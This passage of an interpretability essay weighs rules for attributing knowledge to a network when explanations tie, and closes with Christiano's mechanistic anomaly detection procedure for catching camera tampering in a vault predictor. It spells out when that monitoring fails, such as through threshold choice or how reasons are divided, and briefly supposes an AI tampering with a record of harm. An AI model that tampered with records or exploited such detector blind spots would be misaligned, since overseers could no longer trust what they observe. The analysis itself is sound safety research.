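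*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every such explanation and relevant if it occurs in at least one. Relevance matters, for example, to someone who wants to know whether a classifier's decision could depend on a sensitive feature. The paper proves how hard it is to test for these properties in several families of classifiers, and gives algorithms for two of those families that scaled well in experiments.

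We can test whether a feature is necessary without listing all the explanations, by holding every other feature fixed and varying this one. If the decision never changes, the other features are sufficient, so some minimal explanation leaves this one out. If the decision does change, no set without this feature is sufficient, so every explanation contains it.

Even a simple classifier may have no necessary features. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two cameras, *a* and *b*, shows the diamond, and both cameras show it. Either camera alone guarantees the output, so there are two minimal explanations, {*a*} and {*b*}, which share no features.

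The quick test works because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Internal mechanisms don't have this property. In the two-camera network, Route A still works when every gate in Route B is set to 0. But setting only the gate for "*a* and *b*" to 0 makes Route B output 1 whenever either camera shows the diamond, and the network gives the wrong answer when both do. The quick test would therefore count this gate as part of every explanation, although the explanation by Route A doesn't include it.

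Under the every rule, an attribution based on mechanistic explanations is much harder to confirm than to reject. One tied explanation that fails to support *P* is enough to reject it, but confirming it requires ruling out every such explanation. In a large network, researchers can usually say only that all the explanations found so far support *P*. Theorems such as those on natural latents can sometimes justify a stronger conclusion, but only when their conditions hold.

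### How rivals empty the result

Under the every rule, adding an explanation to *T* removes any attribution that the new explanation does not support. It can never add an attribution, because any attribution that all explanations in the larger set support already had the support of all those in the smaller set. Exact copies and restatements do no harm, however many there are, since they support the same attributions as the original. This is an advantage when thousands of interpretations differ only in notation.

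If every tied explanation must support an attribution, even occasional disagreement can rule it out. Suppose each explanation has a 1 in 20 chance of failing to support a given attribution, independently of the others. Ten explanations would all support it about 60% of the time. With 85, the number of circuits Méloux and colleagues found in their main example, that falls to about 1.3%. Real explanations of one network have much in common, so the chance of full agreement should fall more slowly than this. But a looser tolerance for ties admits more explanations, and the ones it adds have worse scores than those already admitted.

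A single contrived explanation is enough to rule out an attribution if it ties with the best one. For almost any fact, the task can be done without computing it, for example by looking up the answer in a table. If the score ignores the complexity of the alignment map, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that an explanation based on such a method can tie with the best one, and the requirement would then rule out attributing almost anything to the network beyond its outputs.

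Comparing the lengths of explanations does not help us choose between them if anyone may choose the vocabulary. Lewis pointed out that for any system of laws, we can invent a predicate *F* that applies to everything in exactly those worlds where the system is true. The system then shrinks to one axiom, "Everything is *F*". He concluded that a perfectly simple system could contain every truth, which would make every regularity a law. Researchers could use the same trick to write any explanation of a network as a single invented term, so all the explanations that fit equally well would tie.

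Van Fraassen describes two options if no language has a special status. If the best theory must be best in every language, there will probably be no best theory. If it only has to be best in one language, there may be so many best theories that they share little more than tautologies. The camera network has both problems. Neither route is best under every way of counting gates, and the routes that are best under some way of counting share only the attribution that restates the output.

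The rule can imply that a capable network knows almost nothing. The vault's predictor may forecast the video correctly under dozens of kinds of tampering, and most of the tied explanations may include a variable for the diamond. But if even one relies instead on stored associations between actions and pixels, we can credit the predictor only with producing the right video, which the owner could already see. Worse, a reader may take the short list of attributions as a sign that there is nothing inside the network to worry about.

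### What the remedies cost

Lewis's own remedy was to require the basic terms of a system's axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties, which excludes *F*. Barry Loewer objected that this is circular, because we need to know the natural properties to find the laws and the laws to find the natural properties. Lewis answered that scientists discover the two together. Meyer argues that this fails in a world with no real laws, where a bad initial vocabulary that happened to produce regularities would have no rival and never be corrected. Researchers run a similar risk if they choose a network's features because they allow short explanations, and then use those features to decide which explanations are short. The risk is greatest where the network has memorised its data and there is no simpler structure that could lead them to correct their choice.

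Another remedy is to discard redundant explanations before comparing the rest. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring the constraints between features can produce a very large number of superfluous explanations. Suppose a classifier predicts high electricity use in summer, and its inputs include both the month and the season. Given that July is always in summer, "it is July" and "it is summer" each guarantee the prediction for a day in July. But the second also covers August, so we can drop the first. Cooper and Amgoud base their test on coverage, the set of cases that an explanation explains. For the vault, preferring wide coverage has a further drawback, because the network may use a special mechanism for the rare cases of tampering, and an explanation of that mechanism would cover little else.

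A smaller tolerance for what counts as a tie also removes rivals. But as it approaches zero, the rule that every tied explanation must support an attribution comes to require a unique best explanation except in exact ties, and a trivial change of encoding can decide which explanation is left. Requiring explanations to cover more interventions is a better way to break ties, because under this rule, removing a rival can only add attributions. Choosing and running the interventions takes work, and some of them will put the network in states that never occur in normal use.

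An explanation can block an attribution merely by leaving the matter open. A weaker rule would require only that at least one tied explanation support *P* and none rule it out, but this could produce inconsistent attributions. Suppose that on one explanation the network tracks the diamond, and it is left open whether it also tracks the thief. On a second, the network tracks the thief, and it is left open whether it also tracks the diamond. On a third, the network has room to track only one of them, and it is left open which. Under the weaker rule, the network tracks the diamond, tracks the thief, and does not track both.

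Keeping the strict rule and reporting which explanations exclude attributions is safer. Researchers can remove each explanation from *T* in turn and list the attributions this restores. If removing one explanation restores most of the excluded attributions, researchers should examine that explanation, starting with its vocabulary and alignment map. If no single removal restores more than a few, several explanations exclude the same attributions, and researchers need new experiments to decide between them.

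## Accepting support from any tied explanation, or weighing them

Let *T* again be the set of tied explanations of a network *M*. The opposite policy, the *any rule*, attributes knowledge of *P* to *M* if at least one explanation in *T* supports *P*.

Under this rule, we accept all five attributions in the table for the two-camera network, since at least one route supports each. But if we treat denials the same way, we have to accept both that the network uses whether both cameras show the diamond and that it doesn't, because under route A it doesn't. The same happens with three of the other facts.

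Credulous inference follows the same logic, and so does the test for whether a feature is relevant to a classifier's decision.

Under the any rule, adding an explanation to *T* can only add attributions, so attributions are easy to confirm and hard to reject. Researchers who find one supporting explanation needn't list the others, but they must show that it ties for best. If somebody later finds a better explanation, as happened with the permutation networks, the supporting one drops out of *T* and its attributions may no longer hold.

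### True under some interpretation

Subvaluationism lets us accept both a claim and its denial without having to accept everything else, as standard logic would require. Dominic Hyde proposed it in 1997 as a theory of vague words and a counterpart to supervaluationism. As Cobreros (2013) explains in *Vagueness*, subvaluationists call a sentence true if it is true on at least one acceptable way of making its words precise.

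For the man of 181 cm, with 180 cm and 182 cm as acceptable boundaries for "tall", "he is tall" is true because of the first boundary and "he is not tall" is true because of the second. But "he is tall and not tall" is false on both boundaries, so the subvaluationist rejects it. In the camera network, the any rule likewise accepts the claim that the network uses whether both cameras show the diamond and the claim that it does not, but no single explanation supports both.

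The problem also arises with claims that don't contradict each other. Route A supports the claim that the network uses whether only the first camera shows the diamond, and Route B supports the claim that it uses whether both do, but neither route supports the claim that the network uses both facts. This mirrors the every rule, which can accept "one or the other" without accepting either part.

If an explanation supports a claim, it also supports whatever follows from that claim alone. But a conclusion drawn from two accepted claims may have no support, because the claims may come from different explanations. Cobreros points out that this can happen even in the step from "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*" to "*B*". In the logic that subvaluationists use, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. The sentence "If the network uses whether both cameras show the diamond, it also uses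 the time of day" is therefore true on Route A, where the first part is false. The first part is true on Route B. The any rule therefore accepts both premises, although the network doesn't use the time of day on either route.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a serious enough flaw to reject a theory of vagueness. Odrowąż-Sypniewska, in *Heaps and Gluts*, argues that subvaluationism shares the main shortcomings of supervaluationism and handles the paradox of the heap badly. *The prospects of a paraconsistent response to vagueness* argues that neither theory is more conservative than the other and that both are equally objectionable. For attributions of knowledge, researchers can limit the problem by recording which explanations support each attribution and combining two attributions only if one explanation supports both. With this rule, an engineer who learns from one explanation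 that the predictor tracks the diamond, and from another that it tracks the thief, won't conclude that the predictor could report who took the diamond.

### How much the any rule lets in

Keeping such a record prevents bad combinations but not wrong individual attributions. If each of 85 tied explanations had an independent 1 in 20 chance of wrongly supporting a given attribution, at least one would do so almost 99% of the time. Overlap between real explanations should lower this figure, but a false attribution is still more likely to be accepted when many explanations are tied.

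A method for finding knowledge in language models illustrates the extreme case. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for what a model takes to be true without using any correct answers. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". CCS then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations on each text and outputs a probability that the text is true. Let *p*⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training minimises the sum, over all questions, of

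(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when one of the probabilities is 0, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. The hope was that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions gives a probe with zero loss under contrast-consistent search. Suppose a feature *h* is 1 or 0 for each question, and the probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss, (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))², is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the second, min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)², is 0 because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. For ten questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such features, and they all tie.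 They include the right answers, the wrong answers, and whether the question has an even number of letters. A second theorem extends the result to probes with nonzero loss, using a slightly corrected version of the loss. For any such probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is a probe that has the same loss and classifies them that way.

If a perfect score on this test counted as support, the any rule would accept both that the model takes the answer to every question to be "yes" and that it takes every answer to be "no". The test is much weaker than the definition of support used here, since a probe shows at most that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. The theorems show only that such probes exist. CCS uses simple linear probes, which may be unable to express most of these features, and training might favour the feature that corresponds to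 knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, when the models classify movie reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. These probes differed from the less successful ones only in their random starting values.

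In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random for each review. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that even this result has more than one explanation, since the probe may have tracked what Alice thinks or merely whether the word for her opinion matched the label at the end of the prompt. In a third test, the prompt described Alice as always misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics.

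CCS also agreed with principal component analysis more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most and ignores consistency, so the consistency test in CCS apparently contributed little to its answers. Farquhar and colleagues expected better tests to have similar problems, because a capable model probably represents the beliefs of many people, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own.

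Chinchilla is several generations old, so its accuracy figures are of historical interest, but the proofs don't depend on the model. Other researchers have added requirements beyond consistency. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers changed the activations that a probe read as a black piece on one square so that it read a white piece. The network's moves then suited the altered board, which is evidence that it used the information. The paper also describes 2024 work by Feng and colleagues, whose probes detect a name, a country and whether the model connects the two, and so recover facts such as where somebody lives. But these probes need training data with known answers, which are easy to get for a board game or a miniature world and much harder to get for the cases that worry the vault's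 owner.

### Letting the cost of errors decide

A rule that accepts too many claims can still be good for deciding what to investigate. Suppose the owner suspects that the predictor detects tampering with the cameras. If one of the tied explanations supports this, engineers can spend a day looking for the variable it describes. At worst they waste a day. If they ignore the explanation and it was right, the owner loses a warning system that was already inside the network, and may also lose the diamond the cameras guard.

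If the alignment map is unrestricted, some tied explanation will support almost any attribution. The any rule would then raise so many warnings that they would be useless, because the engineers wouldn't know where to start. Even with sensible limits on the map, the rule treats an attribution supported by only one of 85 tied explanations the same as one supported by 84 of them.

The third option is to weigh the explanations. Give each explanation in *T* a weight, so that all the weights add up to 1, and let *w* be the total weight of those that support *P*. Let *F* be the cost of a false attribution and *M* the cost of missing a true one. If *w* is the probability that the attribution is true, making it has an expected cost of (1 − *w*)*F*, and not making it has an expected cost of *wM*. Making it is cheaper when

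*w* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false attribution wastes one day of work and a missed one is nine times as bad, then *F* = 1, *M* = 9 and the threshold is 0.1. At that threshold, nine attributions in ten are false on average, and the nine days they waste are as bad as the one miss that the tenth prevents.

The harm from each kind of error depends on how the attribution will be used. "The predictor detects tampering" gives engineers a reason to investigate, and a false lead does little harm. But a false attribution is the dangerous mistake if the owner would dismiss the guards because of it. With *F* = 9 and *M* = 1, the threshold rises to 0.9. If *w* is 0.3, the engineers should investigate, but the owner should keep the guards.

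*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses the same formula to test how language models make decisions. In one task, a model decides whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. If missing a case is *r* times as bad as a needless test, the model should recommend a test once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(*r* + 1), which is 10% for *r* = 9. Of the three models whose thresholds the paper presents, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the prescribed values. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording and were often higher when the same choice was posed as a bet. Anyone who asks a model to weigh explanations should therefore check that it gives each error the stated weight.

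The every rule requires *w* = 1, and the any rule requires only *w* > 0. No finite positive values of *M* and *F* produce either threshold, but the rules can still give the same verdicts as weighing when *T* is small. With *n* equally weighted explanations, the smallest nonzero support is 1/*n*, so the any rule matches weighing if *M* is more than *n* − 1 times *F*. For the two camera routes, a miss only has to be worse than a false attribution. For 85 explanations, it has to be more than 84 times as bad. The every rule matches weighing when *F* is at least *n* − 1 times *M*.

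Choosing the weights is harder than choosing the costs. If scores are in bits, one option is to give an explanation that is one bit worse half the weight. Explanations with exactly equal scores then get equal weights, but researchers must first decide what counts as one explanation. Suppose *T* contains Route A and Route B, and only Route B supports the claim about both cameras, so the claim has a weight of 0.5. If we add eight restatements of Route A and weight all ten entries equally, the claim's weight drops to 0.1 and the attribution no longer exceeds the threshold, even though the network hasn't changed. Restatements don't affect the every rule or the any rule, but weighing requires researchers to group them first. In Méloux and colleagues' main example, researchers would also have to decide whether to give equal weight to the 85 circuits or to the 45,543 interpretations.

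Explanations that leave *P* open must be treated separately, since they are not evidence against *P*. If explanations with a total weight of 0.05 support *P* and explanations with a total weight of 0.2 leave it open, the probability of *P* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. These weights don't determine whether *P* meets a threshold of 0.1, so the explanations that leave it open need more detail.

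### Planning for the worst plausible theory

Weighing explanations can go wrong when the correct one is in the minority. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory, and the committee must judge whether an action is safe. If nine of ten members put the chance of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%, the average is 6.9%, so a committee that tolerates risks up to 10% approves the action. But if the tenth member is right, the action has a 60% chance of causing harm.

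Taking the highest estimate instead guarantees that the committee never underestimates the risk. This applies the "any" rule to danger and the "every" rule to safety, because one theory is enough to block an action but approving it requires all of them. For networks, this combination would treat a predictor as possibly knowing about a theft if any tied explanation supports this, and rule it out only if all of them contradict it. The combination can never accept both a claim and its negation, but it can accept two claims that no single explanation supports together.

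Real theories are rarely equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues rank them by their probability given the data. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. They prove that the true theory stays in the set of kept theories at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability. For example, if that initial probability was 1 in 100, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0005. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory's initial probability was zero.

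Such a small α keeps many theories, which makes the safeguard too cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with ten actions, where a higher reward is better until it exceeds a limit and causes an explosion. The player learns how the game works from each reward. With α close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a safeguard that averages over all the theories.

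Bengio and colleagues also describe a tie like the one in the vault case. Under one theory, a certain signal means that harm has occurred, and under another it means that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the two theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. If the recording fails, the data will favour the second theory, which is the wrong one for anybody who cares about harm itself. Weighing the theories would make the verdict depend on how plausible they seemed before there were any data. The worst-case method avoids this if α is small enough to keep both theories, because it then uses whichever predicts more harm. If the first theory counts tampering with the record as harmful, an AI system could avoid tampering even the first time, before any data had separated the theories.

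### Ranges over equally accurate models

Statisticians have a similar problem when many models predict the same data about equally well but rely on different variables. They call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, report a range instead of choosing a model. They first collect every model in a given class whose expected loss is within a tolerance of a benchmark, which they call a Rashomon set. For each model, they measure its reliance on a variable:

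Reliance = loss with the variable scrambled / loss with the variable intact

A value of 1 means that scrambling the variable leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means that the loss doubles. The result is the lowest and highest reliance in the set. If the lowest value is above 1, every accurate model relies on the variable. If only the highest value is above 1, at least one model relies on it and at least one may not. The range therefore shows what both the "every" rule and the "any" rule would conclude.

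Suppose the diamond is in the vault on half of all nights, and two cameras always agree and are right 90% of the time. A model that reads only the first camera is wrong on 10% of nights. If we shuffle that camera's readings between nights, the model is wrong 50% of the time, so its reliance on the first camera, the ratio of the two error rates, is 5. A model that reads only the second camera is just as accurate, and its reliance on the first is 1. Reliance on each camera therefore ranges from 1 to 5.

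Two separate ranges don't show which combinations of reliance are possible. Each range allows its camera to be ignored, but no accurate model ignores both cameras, and none has a reliance of 5 on each. Shuffling both cameras' readings together shows that every accurate model has a reliance of 5 on the pair. The equivalent for a network's knowledge is to test disjunctions and conjunctions of facts directly, instead of inferring them from separate verdicts on each fact.

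Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they studied a class of models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them are probably not the main factors in the scores. For this conclusion, it is enough that one accurate model in the class relies on these variables to the same degree as COMPAS, even if COMPAS itself isn't in the class.

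The same weaker assumption would be enough for networks. Even if *T* doesn't contain the correct explanation, the any rule will identify a piece of the network's knowledge as long as at least one tied explanation is right about that piece.

Fisher and colleagues had practical ways to compute the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but left neural networks as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing measures of a variable's importance across all the models in a Rashomon set were unstable. An interval for a network could be unstable too, so researchers should recompute it on new data samples before relying on its endpoints.

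### Whether one tied explanation is the true one

The formula for *w* assumes that exactly one of the tied explanations is true. The camera network violates this assumption, because each tied explanation wrongly excludes the other route. Equal weights give the claim about both cameras a probability of 0.5, while the explanation that also covers interventions supports it outright. The any rule makes all five correct attributions here but also accepts four false denials. The every rule misses four of the five attributions.

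More data or more interventions can correct mistakes of this kind, but Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) raises a more basic difficulty. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item, and beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour. Two observers of the same data may prefer different patterns, one a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a more complicated pattern with fewer. Dennett accepts that two substantially different sets of beliefs might fit a person's behaviour in this way, and that no deeper fact would make one of them the person's real beliefs.

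If he is right about a particular tie, *w* is not a probability. Neither explanation is the true one, so the weights can't express uncertainty about which is true. They only measure how much of the acceptable description supports the attribution. It then makes no sense to multiply *w* by the harm of missing a correct attribution, because there is no fact about whether the attribution is correct. This view is most plausible when no possible intervention could break the tie. If researchers can still force a gate and get different predictions from the two explanations, there is a further fact about the mechanism, whether or not there is one about beliefs.

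The owner can avoid the difficulty by estimating the probability of something observable. Suppose engineers look back at 100 earlier attributions with about as much support as the present one, and find that in 20 of them, changing the supposed variable changed the predicted video as expected. They can then use 0.2 in the formula in place of *w*, with *F* and *M* as the harm from being wrong about that test. The result doesn't depend on any explanation being uniquely true, but it is reliable only to the extent that the earlier cases resemble the present one.

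One definition in recent philosophy of language models comes close to accepting support from any tied explanation. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, summarise interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are "predicted sufficiently well" by assuming that it is rational and has them. The prediction doesn't have to be the best one, so if two incompatible sets of beliefs both predict well enough, the system apparently has both. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems too readily. A stricter standard for "sufficiently well" would reduce the number of rival interpretations but couldn't guarantee that only one remains.

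Smolin and Wilder tested whether one belief is enough to predict a model's behaviour. For each of 500 cases in three areas, they asked a model for 16 judgments and decisions that all depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They then estimated the model's degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable.

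This works only because Smolin and Wilder require that a stronger belief always make the corresponding action more likely. Without any restriction, one number could encode any behaviour. They also tried a version with two hidden numbers and one with more flexible curves, and neither predicted detectably better, which is evidence against needing a second belief to explain these answers. But this doesn't show which mechanism produces the one belief, because a direct translator and a human simulator could both pass if people are never fooled in the cases tested.

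Chalmers describes himself as an explanatory pluralist and denies that beliefs and desires give the "unique best explanation" of what an AI system does. An account of the algorithm may predict behaviour better, while an account in terms of beliefs gives reasons and reveals generalisations. The two accounts serve different purposes, so it is easy to accept both, but this pluralism leaves open what to do when two accounts of the same kind attribute different beliefs. Chalmers observes that theories which derive a state's content from how the system uses it often leave that content indeterminate. He adds that philosophers increasingly combine use with what causes the state, which would break some ties.

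He also considers models whose answers to a question change with the wording of the prompt. He compares them to people who are, in Eric Schwitzgebel's phrase, "in-between believing", with no definite belief but perhaps one relative to the context. The same description would suit a network whose tied explanations still conflict after every available test. It is more informative than giving no verdict, provided that it comes with the explanations on each side.

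Some ties between explanations disappear when researchers attribute knowledge to a model in a particular context instead of to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to entities tied to threads of conversation, and he attributes "quasi-beliefs" to those entities instead of to the underlying model. If one explanation fits a network after one line of reasoning and its rival fits after another, researchers should make a separate attribution for each context before they apply any rule for ties.

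## Comparing new cases with a fixed reference explanation

When a plan's predicted video shows the diamond in place, the vault's owner may only need to know whether the diamond appears safe for the usual reason or for some other one, rather than everything the predictor knows. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to determine only this, by comparing each new case with a fixed reference explanation. If that works, nobody has to rank all the possible explanations of a new case, and it might not matter if several are equally good.

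In his interview with Filan, Xu introduced the idea with the example of a factory that measures its widgets and withholds any that are far from the average, although nobody there can say what makes a widget bad. An AI system's outputs can look normal on every available measurement even when something is wrong, so the comparison has to be between the mechanisms that produce them. Whether an input raises an alarm should depend on whether the network handles it in a new way, not on how unusual the input looks.

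### The procedure

Christiano states the problem for any function *f* that assigns a number to each input, such as how safe the diamond appears in the predicted video. On the trusted data, *f* varies around its average. For a new input, the question is how much of the difference between *f* and that average comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on the trusted data. His 2022 procedure has five steps:

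1. Find an explanation π of the behaviour on the trusted data, for example of why the diamond usually appears safe. This is the reference explanation.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour that comes from bad reasons, such as tampering.
3. Form sub-explanations of π by keeping some of its mechanisms and dropping others. A sub-explanation is adequate if it still covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data.
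4. For a new input, work out how much of the behaviour each adequate sub-explanation explains, and take the lowest figure.
5. Raise an alarm if that figure is low.

Christiano points out that trusted data can involve bad reasons. If tampering had some small probability when the data were collected, the best explanation will include it, even if it never happened. Researchers only need to be confident that the bad parts of π add up to less than ε, without knowing which parts they are. Any sub-explanation that covers all but ε of π might then be the full list of good reasons, and the procedure uses whichever of these explains the new case worst.

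Christiano's short summary in the comments on his post reverses the last step, raising an alarm when every adequate sub-explanation covers the new case. The post's appendix and his other replies match the version above.

### One behaviour, divided in two ways

Suppose the diamond appears safe on each trusted night for exactly one of three reasons. Nobody comes near the vault on 60% of those nights, a locked door stops a thief on 39%, and somebody tampers with the camera on 1%. With ε = 0.02, a sub-explanation must cover at least 98% of the behaviour.

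| Reasons kept | Share covered | Adequate | Covers a locked-door night | Covers a tampering night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | yes | yes | yes |
| Nobody comes, locked door | 0.99 | yes | yes | no |
| Nobody comes, tampering | 0.61 | no | no | yes |
| Locked door, tampering | 0.40 | no | yes | yes |

If somebody tampers with the camera on a new night, one adequate sub-explanation covers none of the behaviour, so the lowest coverage is 0 and the procedure raises an alarm. If a door stops a thief, both adequate sub-explanations cover the behaviour fully, so the procedure raises no alarm. The owner wants both of these results.

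Now suppose the vault has 39 doors, each of which stopped a thief on 1% of the trusted nights, and the reference lists them separately. The reference covers the same behaviour as before, but a sub-explanation can now leave out any one door and still cover 0.99, so every night on which a door stops a thief raises an alarm. If future nights resemble the trusted ones, 40% of them will raise alarms, and 39 out of 40 alarms will be false.

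Lowering ε doesn't help. At ε = 0.005, an adequate sub-explanation can't leave out any reason with a share of 0.01, so the doors no longer raise alarms, but neither does tampering. In general, if a single reason with share *p* produces the behaviour on the new night, there is an alarm exactly when *p* ≤ ε. This is because a sub-explanation without that reason can cover at most 1 − *p*, by keeping every other reason, and that is enough only when *p* ≤ ε.

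The procedure therefore works only if tampering has a smaller share than the rarest good reason, so that ε can be set between them. If cleaner data reduces the share of tampering to 0.001, then ε = 0.005 separates it from the shares of the doors. But if the reference also distinguishes ten kinds of thief at each door, their shares fall to about 0.001 and the false alarms return. Merging reasons causes the opposite mistake. If a single reason covers every night on which somebody comes to the vault, its share is 0.40 and the procedure doesn't flag the tampering.

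Christiano gives an extreme version in which ε is one in a billion and the diamond's stability depends on a billion equally important types of object permanence. A night when it depends on just one of them looks the same as tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable, and suggests either using a smaller ε or asking the AI for a range of plans that rely on the different reasons in about the usual proportions. The second suggestion works because an adequate sub-explanation covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour, so it also covers about that much of a batch of plans with the same mix of reasons. A smaller ε is an option only if the bad reasons are even rarer than that.

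He also warns that choosing a sub-explanation must be like picking terms from a sum, and must not let anyone sort individual cases into good and bad at will. Otherwise, one could always leave out the new case and keep the rest, so every new case would raise an alarm. This restriction rules out the finest division of the behaviour but doesn't determine which coarser one is right. Surprise accounting might assign more surprise to a list of 39 doors than to one mechanism they share, but using it here would mean ranking explanations again.

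Real cases are also less tidy than these. If 70% of the effect on a new night comes from a locked door and 30% from tampering, the lowest figure with the original three reasons is 0.7, and researchers need a second threshold to decide whether that is low. With 41 reasons, there are more than two trillion sub-explanations. Finding the lowest figure is then a knapsack problem, in which researchers try to drop the reasons that matter most on the new night without letting their combined share on the trusted data exceed ε. Christiano describes the searches for an explanation and a sub-explanation as problems in NP, meaning that a proposed answer is easy to check even if it was hard to find. A second AI's judgment that something looks strange couldn't be checked this way, so he doesn't regard the procedure as simply handing the problem to another AI.

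### "Every" and "any" inside the procedure

A new case counts as normal only if every adequate sub-explanation covers it, and as odd if any does not. These are the earlier rules for ties, with the adequate sub-explanations replacing the tied set *T* and ε replacing the tolerance. The procedure applies the every rule to "normal" and the any rule to "odd", the same combination used in planning for the worst plausible theory. Raising ε admits more sub-explanations, so it can only add alarms, just as enlarging *T* can only remove attributions under the every rule.

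The members of the set are now parts of a single explanation, so they share its vocabulary, and the set can include a contrived rival only if the reference already contains it. This makes the "every" rule much safer to use. But unlike the number of restatements in *T*, the number of parts can change the result, as when dividing one reason into 39 turned a pass into an alarm.

Christiano connects the procedure to knowledge with a claim he calls fuzzier and more philosophical. If every small heuristic argument that explains the behaviour in training also applies to the current input, then the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. So an input that the model knows is strange will trigger an alarm, but an alarm doesn't imply that the model knows this. With the 39 doors, an alarm can occur on a night when a door works and there is nothing strange to know about. A definition of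 knowledge would need the implication to hold in both directions, so that the network knows a case is odd exactly when some adequate sub-explanation fails to cover it. That definition would imply that the network knows ordinary nights are odd.

Christiano also considers going beyond a single reference. He proposes to be robust over all the parts of π that explain the training behaviour, or "perhaps to be robust over all explanations π" if that doesn't create false alarms. It could easily create them, because a table of the trusted nights and their outputs covers the trusted behaviour perfectly but no new night. If the table counts as an explanation, every new night raises an alarm. Excluding the table requires a standard for explanations, and those that meet it form a set much like *T*.

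With only one reference explanation, the verdict can depend on which of several tied explanations researchers found. For example, the behaviour to explain could be the two-camera network's output of 0, which it gives when the cameras agree. Suppose that on 99% of the trusted nights with this output, neither camera showed the diamond, and on the other 1% both did.

| Reference | Reasons for the output 0, with shares | Verdict at ε = 0.02 when both cameras show the diamond |
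|---|---|---|
| Route A | none of its two-input gates is on (1.00) | passes |
| Route B | "*a* or *b*" is off (0.99); "*a* and *b*" is on (0.01) | alarm |

The trusted data include all four combinations of inputs, so the routes still tie if we count two-input gates, and the procedure has no rule for choosing between them. A reference that contains both routes raises the alarm, because Route B without its rare reason is one of the reference's adequate sub-explanations. A fuller reference therefore includes the tied explanations as sub-explanations, and a case counts as normal only if it is normal under all of them.

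ARC's talk *Heuristic Arguments* also describes a version without sub-explanations. Researchers first explain why a model performs well on trusted data. From that explanation they take the features of the activations that matter, such as the product of three activations, and then look for new inputs on which those features have unusual values. This should work better than looking for unusual activations directly, because many directions in the activations hardly affect the output and the relevant features may not be linear. The result still depends on the reference explanation in the same way. When both cameras show the diamond, Route A's two-input gates have the same values as on most trusted nights, while Route B's have rare values.

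### Alien concepts and constant answers

In the comments on Christiano's post, Kumar worried that the network might have only an imitation of object permanence. His worry rests on a contrast between two explanations of the videos that look safe. People would say that there was a diamond in the vault, that the cameras worked, and that the predictor is accurate. The mechanistic reference explanation traces how the weights turn inputs into pixels. Both explanations hold on the trusted nights, but perhaps only the mechanistic one holds on the night of a theft.

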